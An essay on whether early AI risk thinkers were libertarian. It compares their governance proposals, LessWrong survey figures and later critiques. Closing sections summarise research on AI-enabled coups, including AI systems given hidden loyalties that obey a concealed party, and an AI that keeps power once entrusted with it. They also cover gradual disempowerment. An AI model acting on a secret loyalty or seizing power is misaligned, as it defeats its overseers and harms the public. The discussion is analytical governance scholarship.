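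Almost nothing could count against the inoculation theory, since even a call for regulation from Hughes might be part of the disguise. A fairer test is what people wanted before there was an image to repair. In 1986 Drexler wanted allied governments to lead the development of nanotechnology, and Hughes says he was arguing for world government in 1978. Hughes's strategy document is also poor evidence that he was hiding his politics, because he was openly attacking the anarcho-capitalists in his own movement.

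The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). Their acronym combines transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that a shared vision of utopia now drives the race to build human-level AI. On their account, the bundle can include both people who warn about AI and people who are eager for it. Extropianism is only one of the seven, and libertarian politics is a fairly small part of their case.

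Dale Carrico, a longtime critic of transhumanism, was more concerned with the movement's political culture. In his blog's motto, he called for using technology to deepen democracy, and he attacked what he called "Superlative" talk about things like immortality and an end to scarcity. Under his post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a commenter calling himself "Utilitarian" summarised his understanding of Carrico's views, including that libertarian and Objectivist dogmatism pervaded much of the transhumanist community because of the Extropians' role in its history. (Objectivism is the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, who defended capitalism and self-interest.) The commenter agreed that such ideologues were common and frustrating, but said he didn't share their politics. He described Yudkowsky's libertarianism as youthful and mild, and Hanson's as a tendency.

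Another commenter, jimf, went beyond the number of libertarians. He wrote that Objectivism "permeates and distorts" this kind of talk about AI, meaning that their philosophy had influenced the ideas themselves.

These arguments contain several claims that need different evidence:

- Every early AI risk thinker was a libertarian.
- Most of them were.
- The milieu was libertarian, whatever its individual members proposed.
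- All of them relied on libertarian premises, even when they proposed a central authority.

None of these critics' arguments depends on every early thinker having been a libertarian. A casual reader might get that idea from a sentence that calls the Extropians libertarian and then lists four famous members. Gleiberman and Carrico write mostly about the milieu, and jimf writes about premises. Gebru and Torres also argue that the early thinkers shared premises, but mainly ones about utopia and human improvement.

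### The proposals side by side

| Author and date | Who decides | What they enforce | Role of markets | Role of existing states | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Allied democracies | Delays to the most dangerous uses of nanotechnology, and defences against replicators | Not central to the plan | Develop the technology together and keep their lead | Recommendation |
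| Hanson, 1994 (uploads) | Many people, firms and governments | The same property and contract law for humans and uploads | Set wages and finance new copies | Keep the peace, and tax uploads if voters insist on action | Mostly analysis, with some recommendations |
| Hanson, 2000 (futarchy) | Voters choose goals and betting markets choose policies | Whatever policies the markets favour | Choose policy | Carry out the policies | Recommendation |
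| Yudkowsky, 2001 (Sysop) | A friendly superintelligence | A ban on coercion and abuse, and property rights | Free exchange after one equal division | None needed | Forecast of what a good AI would choose |
| Hibbard, 2003 | Governments, under pressure from a public movement | Safety rules for AI | Companies build AI within the rules | Regulate | Recommendation |
| Bostrom, 2004 (evolution) | A singleton of some kind | Limits on what competition rewards | Continue, with taxes and subsidies | Could form a singleton or give way to one | Analysis |
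| Goertzel, 2004 (Steward) | A machine slightly smarter than people | A ban on dangerous research | Not central to the plan | Small city-states live under the machine | Recommendation if self-improving AI looks too dangerous |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 (extrapolated volition) | An AI acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes | Whatever those wishes require | Left open | Left open | Recommendation of a starting procedure |
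| Hughes, 2008 | The United Nations and other global bodies | Treaties on dangerous technologies, and licences for DNA printers | Continue, with a tax on currency trades | Fund and strengthen the global bodies | Recommendation |
| Caplan, 2008 | Many independent governments | No new global rules | Continue under competing governments | Stay separate and compete | Recommendation, with estimated probabilities |
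| Bostrom, 2019 (vulnerable world) | Global institutions able to overrule states | Prevention of mass destruction, by surveillance if necessary | Continue, but a few monitored companies supply DNA | Police their own citizens | Analysis, with some milder recommendations |

Hughes's proposals alone refute the claim that everyone was a libertarian. He wanted a tax on currency trades, a standing UN army and tracking devices in laboratory equipment, which is about as far from libertarian policy as a democrat can get. Hibbard wanted a mass movement for regulation, and Drexler wanted governments to run the most important research programme in history.

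The table may make the field look more statist than it was, because several of the entries are conditional. Bostrom argued for a central authority if competition were going to destroy everything people value, or if a certain kind of technology existed. Even Caplan, a well-known libertarian economist, accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be worth running if humanity were otherwise doomed. If Caplan can say that and remain a libertarian, Bostrom's conditional arguments don't tell us much about his politics.

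But the libertarian reading fails as a claim about everyone even without the conditional proposals. If we remove both of Bostrom's papers, the Sysop, the Steward and Hanson's upload essay, we still have Drexler, Hibbard and Hughes, who all made plain recommendations that rely on governments. We do lose the most dramatic evidence, because the proposals that would give one authority power over everyone are mostly forecasts, analyses or last resorts. The firm recommendations are more ordinary.

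### Were most of them libertarians?

Between one and three of the eight authors in the table count as libertarians. Caplan is one, Yudkowsky was one by his own account until some time before 2004, and Hanson denies being one, though many readers would count him anyway.

This isn't enough to show that libertarians were a minority. If 60% of early AI risk thinkers were libertarians, a random sample of eight would still include three or fewer about 17% of the time. These eight were also chosen to show a range of views, so it isn't surprising that their views vary. Adding Max More and Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur who admired Rand, would make the list noticeably more libertarian. The table also gives each author the same weight, although Yudkowsky and Bostrom influenced far more people than Hibbard did, and Caplan wrote about totalitarianism rather than AI.

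The closest thing to a headcount comes from surveys that members of Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong have run since 2009. One question asked respondents to choose a political label from a short list. *2011 Survey Results*, *2012 Survey Results* and *2022 Survey Results* give the figures for those years, and *2023 survey results* (2024) gives the number of responses for every year.

| Year | Responses | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic |
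|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 45.0% | 38.4% | 12.3% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 32.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30.3% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 26.7% | 35.5% | 30.7% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 186 | 33.9% | 27.3% | 23.1% |

Libertarians were the largest group in 2009 but fell short of a majority, and liberals overtook them in 2011. Libertarians still grew in number between those two surveys, from 62 to 352, while socialists grew from 17 to 290. The forum grew, and the newcomers were further to the left. In 2022 libertarians were the largest group again, but they numbered 56 in a small survey. In 2023, with 558 responses, their share was back to about 25%.

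Some of these changes come from how the organisers counted. The 2009 percentages leave out 28 people who gave no readable answer, some of whom sent in political manifestos. Libertarians were 37% of everyone who responded that year, so the fall to 32% two years later was smaller than it looks. In 2014 the organisers renamed "socialist" as "social democratic" without changing the description, and they estimated that this moved about eight percentage points of respondents over from "liberal". The 2009 sample is also small. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and a survey that people choose to answer may be further off.

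A bigger problem is that the surveys measure readers, while the libertarian reading is about authors. About half of the 2012 respondents were lurkers, who read the forum without posting, and only 102 had ever written for its main section. Most respondents weren't especially focused on AI either. In the 2011 survey, 16.5% named unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than named an engineered pandemic. The fact that a third of Yudkowsky's readers called themselves libertarians doesn't make his opinions libertarian, and Bostrom and Hughes did most of their writing elsewhere.

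The word "libertarian" also covers a wide range of views. In 2012 an alternative question offered "progressive" instead of "liberal" and "socialist", and the libertarian share dropped to 23.5%. That year 476 people also reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online test with one scale from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. The averages were −2.4 and −5, somewhat left of centre on economics and strongly anti-authoritarian. In the 2013 survey people rated a basic income 3.8 out of 5, where 5 meant very favourable. In a follow-up poll to one of the early surveys, only 11 of roughly 120 readers chose the category for anarcho-capitalists and supporters of a minimal state.

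The evidence doesn't support the claim that most were libertarians, at least among LessWrong's readers from 2009 onwards, but it doesn't rule the claim out for people writing in the 1990s. A quarter to a third is a very large share for a position that wins few votes in most countries, which is better evidence for the claim about the milieu.

### A libertarian milieu

One reader analysed the answers of 822 people from the 2011 survey and found that those with stronger ties to LessWrong were more likely to be libertarians. The difference came almost entirely from how long they had been in the community. People who had read more of Yudkowsky's essays or earned more points for their comments were no more libertarian than others, so reading the forum probably wasn't making anyone libertarian. The analyst guessed that early members had come from *Overcoming Bias*, a relatively libertarian blog,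 and that later members included more people from outside the United States.

We can't use this trend to estimate how many of the Extropians were libertarians. The libertarian share fell by about four percentage points a year between 2009 and 2014. Extended backwards, that rate implies that libertarians would have made up 100% of the community in 1995, when LessWrong didn't exist and the mailing list had subscribers with all sorts of politics.

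For the 1990s we have to rely on testimony, which is fairly consistent. Bostrom, Hughes and an early subscriber all describe a strong libertarian presence, though they had different reasons to mention it. Gleiberman finds the same politics in the Extropians' own writings. Hughes, who was still complaining about libertarian bias in 2008, might have exaggerated because he was arguing with the libertarians, but Bostrom had less reason to.

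The proposals are weak evidence about that decade, because only three of the eleven in the table come from before 2001. Two are Hanson's, and he finished futarchy in 2000. The third, Drexler's, is older than the Extropians. We could also count Bostrom's evolution paper, since he was circulating a draft by May 2001 and must have been thinking about it earlier. But we can't infer from his 2019 paper what he believed in 1998. People change their minds over twenty years, as More and Yudkowsky did when they moved away from their early libertarianism. Leaving out the 2019 paper doesn't affect the claim about everyone, but it removes the most striking contrast with Hanson.

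The claim about the milieu is therefore the best supported of the four, if it refers only to the Extropians in the early and middle 1990s. It is weaker when extended to other transhumanist groups. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for people of any politics, and the IEET had an explicitly different outlook. Calling the whole period libertarian because of the Extropians gives too much weight to one mailing list.

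It also isn't clear how much a thinker's milieu explains. In a group full of libertarians, someone who wants a stronger United Nations has to keep defending the idea, and may well write more about the dangers of government than they otherwise would. Drexler, Bostrom and Caplan all wrote about those dangers at length. But so have liberals and socialists who lived through the twentieth century, and in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* Bostrom put far more effort into what could go wrong without a central authority than into the dangers of having one.

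### Is the Sysop a minimal state?

The claim about shared premises is harder to refute with a table, because a person can propose a supreme authority for libertarian reasons. Voss shows how a philosophy might influence someone's ideas about AI. In an interview that jimf posted on Carrico's blog, he said that Rand's theory of knowledge had inspired crucial parts of his own theory of intelligence. He also had to spend several months working around her view of free will, which implied that no machine could think like a human. But these ideas were about concepts and the mind, and a socialist could have borrowed them too.

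Yudkowsky's Sysop is the best example of libertarian politics inside a central authority. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the largest justifiable state is a "minimal state", which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else. It may not take from some people to help others. Similarly, the Sysop blocks coercion, protects property and otherwise leaves people alone. Nobody has to support anyone else, apart from the new citizens they create themselves.

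The resemblance goes further than the list of duties. Nozick imagined people without a state who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency comes to dominate its territory and stops outsiders from enforcing their own rights by methods it considers too risky. Because this puts the outsiders at a disadvantage, the agency owes them compensation, which it can provide most cheaply by protecting them too. The Sysop likewise stops people from building the most dangerous defences, such as a rival superintelligence, and protects everyone for free.

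The Sysop doesn't seem to be a minimal state in Nozick's sense, partly because it begins by giving everyone an equal share of the Solar System. Nozick rejected theories that require wealth to follow a pattern such as equality. He asked readers to imagine that everyone starts with equal money and a million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, nobody has done anything wrong, and a government that wanted to restore equality would have to keep interfering with people's free choices.

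Yudkowsky's rule mostly avoids this argument because the Sysop divides things only once, so Chamberlain could keep his $250,000. But Nozick also thought people could come to own unowned things by acquiring them, as long as this didn't leave others worse off. On that view, a company that reached Mercury first and mined it might have a claim to what it had mined, but the Sysop would give it the same share as everyone else. An equal division of natural resources is closer to the left-libertarianism of philosophers such as Hillel Steiner, who think that people own themselves but have equal claims to the natural world. Even a strict follower of Nozick might not object in practice, because each share would be about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, although nearly all of it would be part of the Sun.

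Another reason is that nobody could leave the Sysop. In the last part of his book, Nozick describes a "framework for utopia" in which people form whatever communities they like and may leave any of them. People under the Sysop could move between communities, but every community would run on the Sysop. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because Nozick's framework also needs some authority to protect the right to leave, and people can't leave that authority by changing communities. But citizens of an ordinary minimal state can emigrate if theirs goes bad, while the Sysop would cover all of human space.

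How the Sysop comes to power matters more. Nozick thinks a state is legitimate only if it could arise without violating anyone's rights, so he tells a story in which it grows out of a protection agency that its customers chose. The Sysop would take control before anyone had agreed to it. Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's plans over consent, so on this point he is much closer to Nozick than Yudkowsky is.

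The reasons for the rules differ too. Nozick treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, so a state may not coerce an innocent person even to prevent more coercion elsewhere. He called the opposite view, in which the goal is to minimise the total number of rights violations, a "utilitarianism of rights". Yudkowsky's AI would adopt the Sysop's rules only because they led to a good outcome, and would drop them if it found something better.

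So the Sysop has libertarian rules, an egalitarian starting point and a justification that Nozick would have rejected. It is fair to say that Yudkowsky's libertarianism shaped the scenario. But he was the member of the circle who said he had been a libertarian, so his scenario is where we would expect to find libertarian premises. They are much harder to find in Bostrom's plan to tax the most productive minds and subsidise the happiest, and Hughes seems to have none.

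A defender of the claim could weaken the shared premise to valuing individual choice and fearing tyranny. All these writers probably did both, but most liberals and many socialists do too, so the premise would no longer be libertarian.

Utilitarianism is a better candidate for an idea that many of them shared, and Gleiberman herself puts it at the centre of her account. She quotes Bostrom's calculation that colonising our part of the universe one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care even more about making sure colonisation happens at all, and that their top priority should be reducing existential risk. Someone who accepts this reasoning can't treat property rights or low taxes as fixed limits. If a world government would reduce the risk by even a tiny fraction of a percent, the number of future lives at stake would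 outweigh almost any loss of liberty today. Not everyone in the circle was a utilitarian, but utilitarianism leads more easily than libertarianism to both Hanson's trillions of poor but contented uploads and Bostrom's global surveillance.

The 2009 LessWrong survey gives another reason to doubt that libertarian politics determined people's views of AI. Its respondents were the most libertarian sample in the table. Of the 114 who had an opinion on whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's version of the Singularity was right, 75% sided with Yudkowsky, who expected one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else, and 25% sided with Hanson, who expected a competitive economy. So most of those with an opinion expected a future that would not be shaped mainly by the market. The question was about what would happen, not what should happen, so they may have disliked the future they expected.

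### Laws for people and plans for superintelligence

Yudkowsky has offered his own definition of a libertarian. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (about 2016), the science journalist John Horgan asked him what he would do first as king of the world. Yudkowsky replied with what he called "the libertarian test", in which you imagine that you have gained power and notice whether you think first of the laws you would pass or the laws you would repeal.

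He added that he was "not an absolute libertarian", but most of his answer passes the test. He wanted an unemployed person to be able to drive someone to work for five dollars without losing benefits, registering a business or hiring a lawyer. He thought employing someone should be as easy as it was in 1900. He would remove obstacles to building houses, shorten copyright to 28 years and let banks that were "too big to fail" go bankrupt. His other proposals are less libertarian. He would keep some safety nets, top up low wages through the tax system instead of setting a minimum wage, tax land and consumption, and copy Singapore's healthcare system, which depends on compulsory savings and public hospitals.

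When Yudkowsky turned to AI, he first imagined creating a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers would earn as much as they could at a top hedge fund and could study parts of the problem without publishing results that might bring the end of the world closer. The original Manhattan Project was one of the largest and most secretive government programmes in American history. He also hoped that his economic deregulation would support this state project by causing a boom, after which grateful citizens would give his government more freedom to deal with AI.

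Yudkowsky didn't think a ban would work. He told Horgan that computers were already everywhere, and that without magical powers or an unshakeable regime, he couldn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. Seven years later he was calling for a worldwide halt that states would enforce with air strikes if necessary, though as far as we can tell his view of taxi licensing hadn't changed.

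A person can consistently think that governments interfere far too much in ordinary life and that AI needs more control than any government has ever had over anything. A bad driver can hurt a few people, but customers can choose another one, and the law can be changed if it turns out to be too lax. Yudkowsky thinks that one badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone, so nobody would be left to choose differently or change the law. Someone who knew only how Yudkowsky voted, or what he thought about the minimum wage, would have been very unlikely to guess what he wanted to do about AI.

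## What the whole range of proposals left out

The early proposals differ widely, but they can still all miss the same important question, because people can reach different conclusions from the same premises. Hanson and Bostrom both started with uploads who copy themselves and compete, and they ended up on opposite sides of the argument about world government. Their disagreement couldn't show whether their shared premises left something out.

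A question counts as a blind spot here if at most two of the eight authors in the comparison table treated it as a problem that needed solving, and if an answer could have changed what they recommended. Whether one power or several should have the final say doesn't count, because the authors addressed it and gave different answers. Nor does the choice of language for a world government, which none of the proposals specifies, because it would hardly change anyone's mind about having such a government.

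Most of these eight authors knew one another's work and argued on the same mailing lists and blogs, so they were likely to notice and miss the same things. If they had worked separately and each had an even chance of raising a question, all eight would have missed it in only one of 256 (2⁸) cases.

### Who would agree to the new order?

Most of the proposals describe the final arrangement in more detail than the transition to it. Power would have to pass from existing governments to a stronger United Nations, a machine or some other authority, and those who lost it might fight.

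Some early thinkers did consider the people these plans would affect. Bostrom warned in 2005 that an elite could use a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, and that creating a singleton by force was risky. If a singleton would do more harm than good, he wrote, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely. Goertzel wanted to persuade as many people as possible to take part in the decision. Hanson told Yudkowsky that many people would see his plan as an act of war.

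In 2004 Yudkowsky observed that most successful revolutions fail at being nice and "go on to wreak havoc". He held that the programmers of a Friendly AI "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and he wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's goals. Yet his plan gave the programmers a vote that nobody else had. Until the AI was irrevocably in motion, they could vote as a team to abandon it or leave that choice to the Last Judge. With a team of 30 and a population of six billion, each programmer would be deciding for 200 million people. Yudkowsky reasoned that a refusal would leave humanity no worse off. That justifies giving the programmers a veto, but it doesn't explain why people outside the project shouldn't have one too.

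The proposals do consider consent, but the plans for a machine guardian include no procedure for obtaining it and no point at which outsiders could stop the project. Hughes's plan has less need of such a procedure, because the United Nations can't get an army or a new tax unless existing governments agree.

### AI companies as political actors

The omission is clearer with companies, which most of the eight gave little to do except employ people and sell things. They wrote instead about governments, small research teams, uploads and machines. Yudkowsky did think academic and corporate researchers were far more likely than terrorists to build a dangerous AI first. In 2004 he was more worried about "brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital". This was a good guess about who would build advanced AI, but he was afraid they would make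 a careless mistake. Even a careful company can lobby against a law, help write the rules it must follow, or know so much more than its regulators that they have to take its word.

Bostrom wrote in 2004 that highly productive minds might lobby for unfair laws, but he was describing a future society of uploads. Hibbard is the one clear exception, since he argued for regulation partly because of what wealthy companies might build for themselves.

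The question could have changed several recommendations. In 2001, Yudkowsky preferred to trust the most advanced projects, which is riskier if their investors are in a hurry. Hughes wanted governments to control exports of advanced AI, but a company with enough influence over a government could get the controls it wanted. Most of these thinkers wrote when AI companies were small, which partly excuses the omission. But railway, oil and tobacco companies had been influencing governments for generations, so the general problem was familiar.

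### Regulators, courts, elections and unions

Ordinary institutions play little part in the Sysop or the freedom tag, but they appear in several of the other proposals. Hughes and Hibbard wrote almost entirely about them, and Drexler's circle expected regulators to inspect molecular machines before the public could use them. Futarchy keeps elected representatives, although it takes the choice of policy away from them. Hanson's uploads live under the same property and contract law as humans, which presumably requires courts.

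Even the plans for a supreme authority allowed for voting. Bostrom wrote that the inhabitants of a singleton or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Yudkowsky expected coherent extrapolated volition to turn gradually into direct voting. As people became wiser, their choices would come closer to what they would want on reflection, until the AI could follow their votes. But he gave no date for this, and the judgment that people were ready would depend on the AI's own predictions.

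None of the eleven proposals gives trade unions a role, although Hanson's forecast of falling wages assumes that workers can't hold out together for more. A union of uploads would probably fail, because if 10,000 uploads went on strike, one strike-breaker with the same skills could replace them with 10,000 copies of herself. Unions would have much more power earlier, while employers still needed people, and could use it to bargain for shares or a guaranteed income. Hanson advised individuals to arrange their own protection and didn't discuss whether they could do better by acting together.

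The proposals mostly gave ordinary institutions too little emphasis rather than leaving them out, and several authors put such institutions at the centre of their plans. Unions are absent, however, which leaves a useful option unexplored.

### People without capital or outside rich countries

The early writers also considered poor people. Hanson worried about those who relied on wages, Rothblatt wanted every country to own part of her treaty body, and Yudkowsky's Sysop would give a villager and a billionaire equal shares.

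In most of these plans, however, others decide what poor people receive. Without a say in that decision, poor people depend on those in charge to stay generous and can do little if their share of the wealth turns out to be too small. Hughes is again an exception, since poor countries already have votes in the United Nations, though he knew that many of their governments didn't represent their people.

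Caplan's preference for many competing governments has a related gap, because competition protects people best when they can leave. Leaving is hardest for poor people whom rich countries won't admit. Caplan has since become a prominent advocate of open borders, which would make leaving easier, but his chapter on totalitarianism relies on competition between states as they are.

Early AI risk thinkers therefore left out two of the four topics: the political power of AI companies, and a say for people who have neither wealth nor a powerful government. They did discuss the other two, consent and ordinary institutions, but seldom explained how an institution would obtain consent.

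### A demand for democracy

The best-known criticism of this kind came from two researchers inside the field. In *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's work of the early 2000s. The approach combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermism, which gives priority to effects on the far future. On Bostrom's definition, even a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years would count as an existential catastrophe if it never made major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

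Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The money came from a small group too. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on the risks of AI. When the philosopher Toby Ord writes that "we" will have time to think once "we" have steered humanity to safety, Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Bill Joy in 2001, but he used it to argue against a ban, while Cremer and Kemp use it to argue for public votes.

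Cremer and Kemp's most practical worry is the "Stomp Reflex", their name for governments' tendency to take new powers in an emergency and keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and parts of it later supported mass surveillance. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. Bostrom's surveillance proposal has another problem, because the armed forces, technology firms and powerful states that would run it are often the ones creating the dangers.

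Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to deliberate about which risks to take, and ordinary people to approve policies before governments adopt them. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups often solve problems better than groups with more expertise but less diversity, and evidence that democracies prevent famines and fight fewer wars. This is good evidence for democracy in general, but it doesn't show that an assembly would judge an unfamiliar technology correctly. The Patriot Act is also an awkward example, since an elected legislature passed it. They can reply that a slow, well-informed assembly differs from a frightened Congress, but then the assembly would have to meet before the emergency. An assembly in one country also can't consent on behalf of people in another.

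Cremer and Kemp also object that the field treats new technology as almost unstoppable. This criticism fits the early texts well. Drexler, Hanson, Hughes, Hibbard, Bostrom and, in 2001, Yudkowsky disagreed about who should be in charge, but they all rejected giving up the most important technologies. They gave reasons for this shared conclusion, but it still narrowed the range of proposals. Cremer and Kemp point to a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed military research on changing the weather, which the United States had tried in Vietnam to prolong the monsoon. The treaty shows that states can give up a technology, though they had much less to gain from controlling the rain than companies and governments now expect from AI.

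Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the field was already diverse and that no techno-utopian approach dominated it. The early proposals were politically varied, which supports this reply, but a field can have varied politics and still have the narrow membership that the survey found. A reader objected that if donors followed majority opinion, nobody would fund risky projects or neglected causes. This is a strong argument about research grants, since the public wasn't asking anyone to study AI risk in 2000. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the public out of decisions about surveillance or superintelligence, because people can't ignore the results of those decisions if they dislike them.

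Cremer also said senior researchers had tried to stop the paper because they feared offending funders. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism, replied that he was sorry and would be glad to help fund serious criticism. His offer was generous, but people inside the movement would still choose which critics to fund.

### Bostrom returns to distribution and legitimacy

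Bostrom had begun to fill some of these gaps before Cremer and Kemp wrote. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) define governance broadly enough to include technology firms and investors as well as states. They try not to choose between political ideologies. They look for a rule f(X) that takes the weight X someone gives to equality today and gives the weight it should have once superintelligence is near. A socialist and a conservative would start from different values of X, but both might have reason to move in the same direction.

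Bostrom and colleagues illustrate their argument about fairness with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a laboratory elsewhere builds a superintelligence, she faces the same risk of death as everyone else, so they argue she should also receive some of the benefit. Sharing it could become cheap relative to world output. Paying each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion annually. For that to be only 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level. That growth requires about six doublings, which would take two centuries at the average pace of the past hundred years, or six months if the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects with ems (emulated human brains). In a society that rich, they argue, having powerful people who are at least slightly generous matters more than how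 generous they are.

They also see that AI could damage democracy even if elections continue. If digital minds can vote, a candidate's supporters could win by copying themselves. A society would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit copying, or accept that people can buy influence by paying for more voters. And if an AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's consent no longer shows that a bargain is fair, and she may need an AI adviser of her own.

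This goes much further than the early proposals, but the girl in Azerbaijan still has no say in whether anyone builds the machine. Bostrom and colleagues say a good decision process needs wisdom, technical understanding, speed and the ability to adapt old norms. They discuss legitimacy, participation and accountability at some length, as principles that people may have to protect, reinterpret or even give up, but do not include them among these requirements. Speed can conflict with participation, since a body that imposes global rules within weeks won't have time to consult many people.

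### How a few people could seize power

Drexler warned in 1986 that a state with advanced machines could do without its people. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the organisation Forethought describe how a small group might use AI to take over any state. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

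The mechanism depends on a weakness that every ruler has now. As the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers have to fight for them and officials have to carry out their orders, and either group can refuse. AI could remove this check in three ways:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI that others then buy and trust, so that it obeys them until the day of the coup.
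- A few senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons.

The second danger would make companies political actors in a way hardly anyone considered in the early years. If one company supplied the AI for a country's army, a few of its engineers might be able to decide whom the army obeys. Davidson and colleagues want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to share their best systems with several parties so that nobody has a monopoly.

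This last remedy conflicts with much of the earlier work. Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared that if many people had a dangerous technology, one of them would eventually misuse it. Giving a parliament, a court and a rival company access to an AI that can design weapons makes a coup harder, but it also makes it easier for the technology to leak. The remedy works best if outsiders can use the system to check on the developer without being able to use its most dangerous abilities.

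On LessWrong, a reader of *AI-enabled coups* objected to treating human coups and AI takeover as separate dangers. The reader argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because they can't also rely on people to control it. An AI with its own goals could then keep the power. If the reader is right, people who worry only about AI takeover still have good reason to guard against human coups.

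### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it or any machine rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI does more of these things better and more cheaply, companies and states will have less reason to care what people want. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws, and weaker laws let them replace more workers. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

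Hanson's economy of uploads shows the scale of the problem, though he used it to study wages rather than political power. Suppose a government collects 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20% from taxes on capital. If wages fall by 90%, capital triples and tax rates stay the same, then for every 100 it used to collect, the government will collect 8 from wages and 60 from capital. Its revenue will fall by about a third, but only about 12% of what remains will come from wages, so it will hardly depend on its workers. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many are undemocratic, but Norway built strong institutions before it found oil and has kept them.

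The main objection is that a slow loss gives people time to react. They would still have votes while their wages fell, and if AI systems do what their users ask, people could get excellent advice on protecting themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But a country that slowed automation to protect its citizens might fall behind one that didn't, and this is the same competition between states that led Bostrom to the singleton. People would also have to act while governments still needed them, when the losses might look too small to worry about.

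### Shares in the company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a model centred on companies. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and let people around the world buy shares. The companies would have stronger corporate governance than usual and follow safety rules set by a government, which would promise not to seize them. Countries could add international agreements where these were useful and feasible.

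Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo roughly approximates, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He wants a worked-out option that people can compare with a state-run Manhattan Project or a new international body. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a 2025 summary on LessWrong, both individuals and foreign governments could invest, and Bostrom thinks the model is robust because it uses long-tested property rights. A country that owns part of the leading company has less reason to attack it or start a reckless race, as long as it trusts the host government to respect its shares.

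Wide ownership may still be very unequal. If the leading company were worth $1 trillion, an equal share for each of eight billion people would cost $125, or six weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the share would cost her more than a year's income. Her government could buy shares for her, but a poor government can't buy many and a corrupt one might keep the profits. Shareholders might also accept a risk that everyone else bears, because they would collect most of the gains. The safety rules are supposed to prevent this, but the government that writes them may be hoping for the same gains. Shares would also be worth little after the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

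*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a rival plan from Forethought, recommends a single international project with a monopoly on AGI. It would be modelled on Intelsat, through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites. One of the plan's main aims is to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The project would give member governments a more direct voice than buying shares would, but its monopoly would concentrate the most powerful AI in one organisation, where a few senior officials might gain exclusive access to it.
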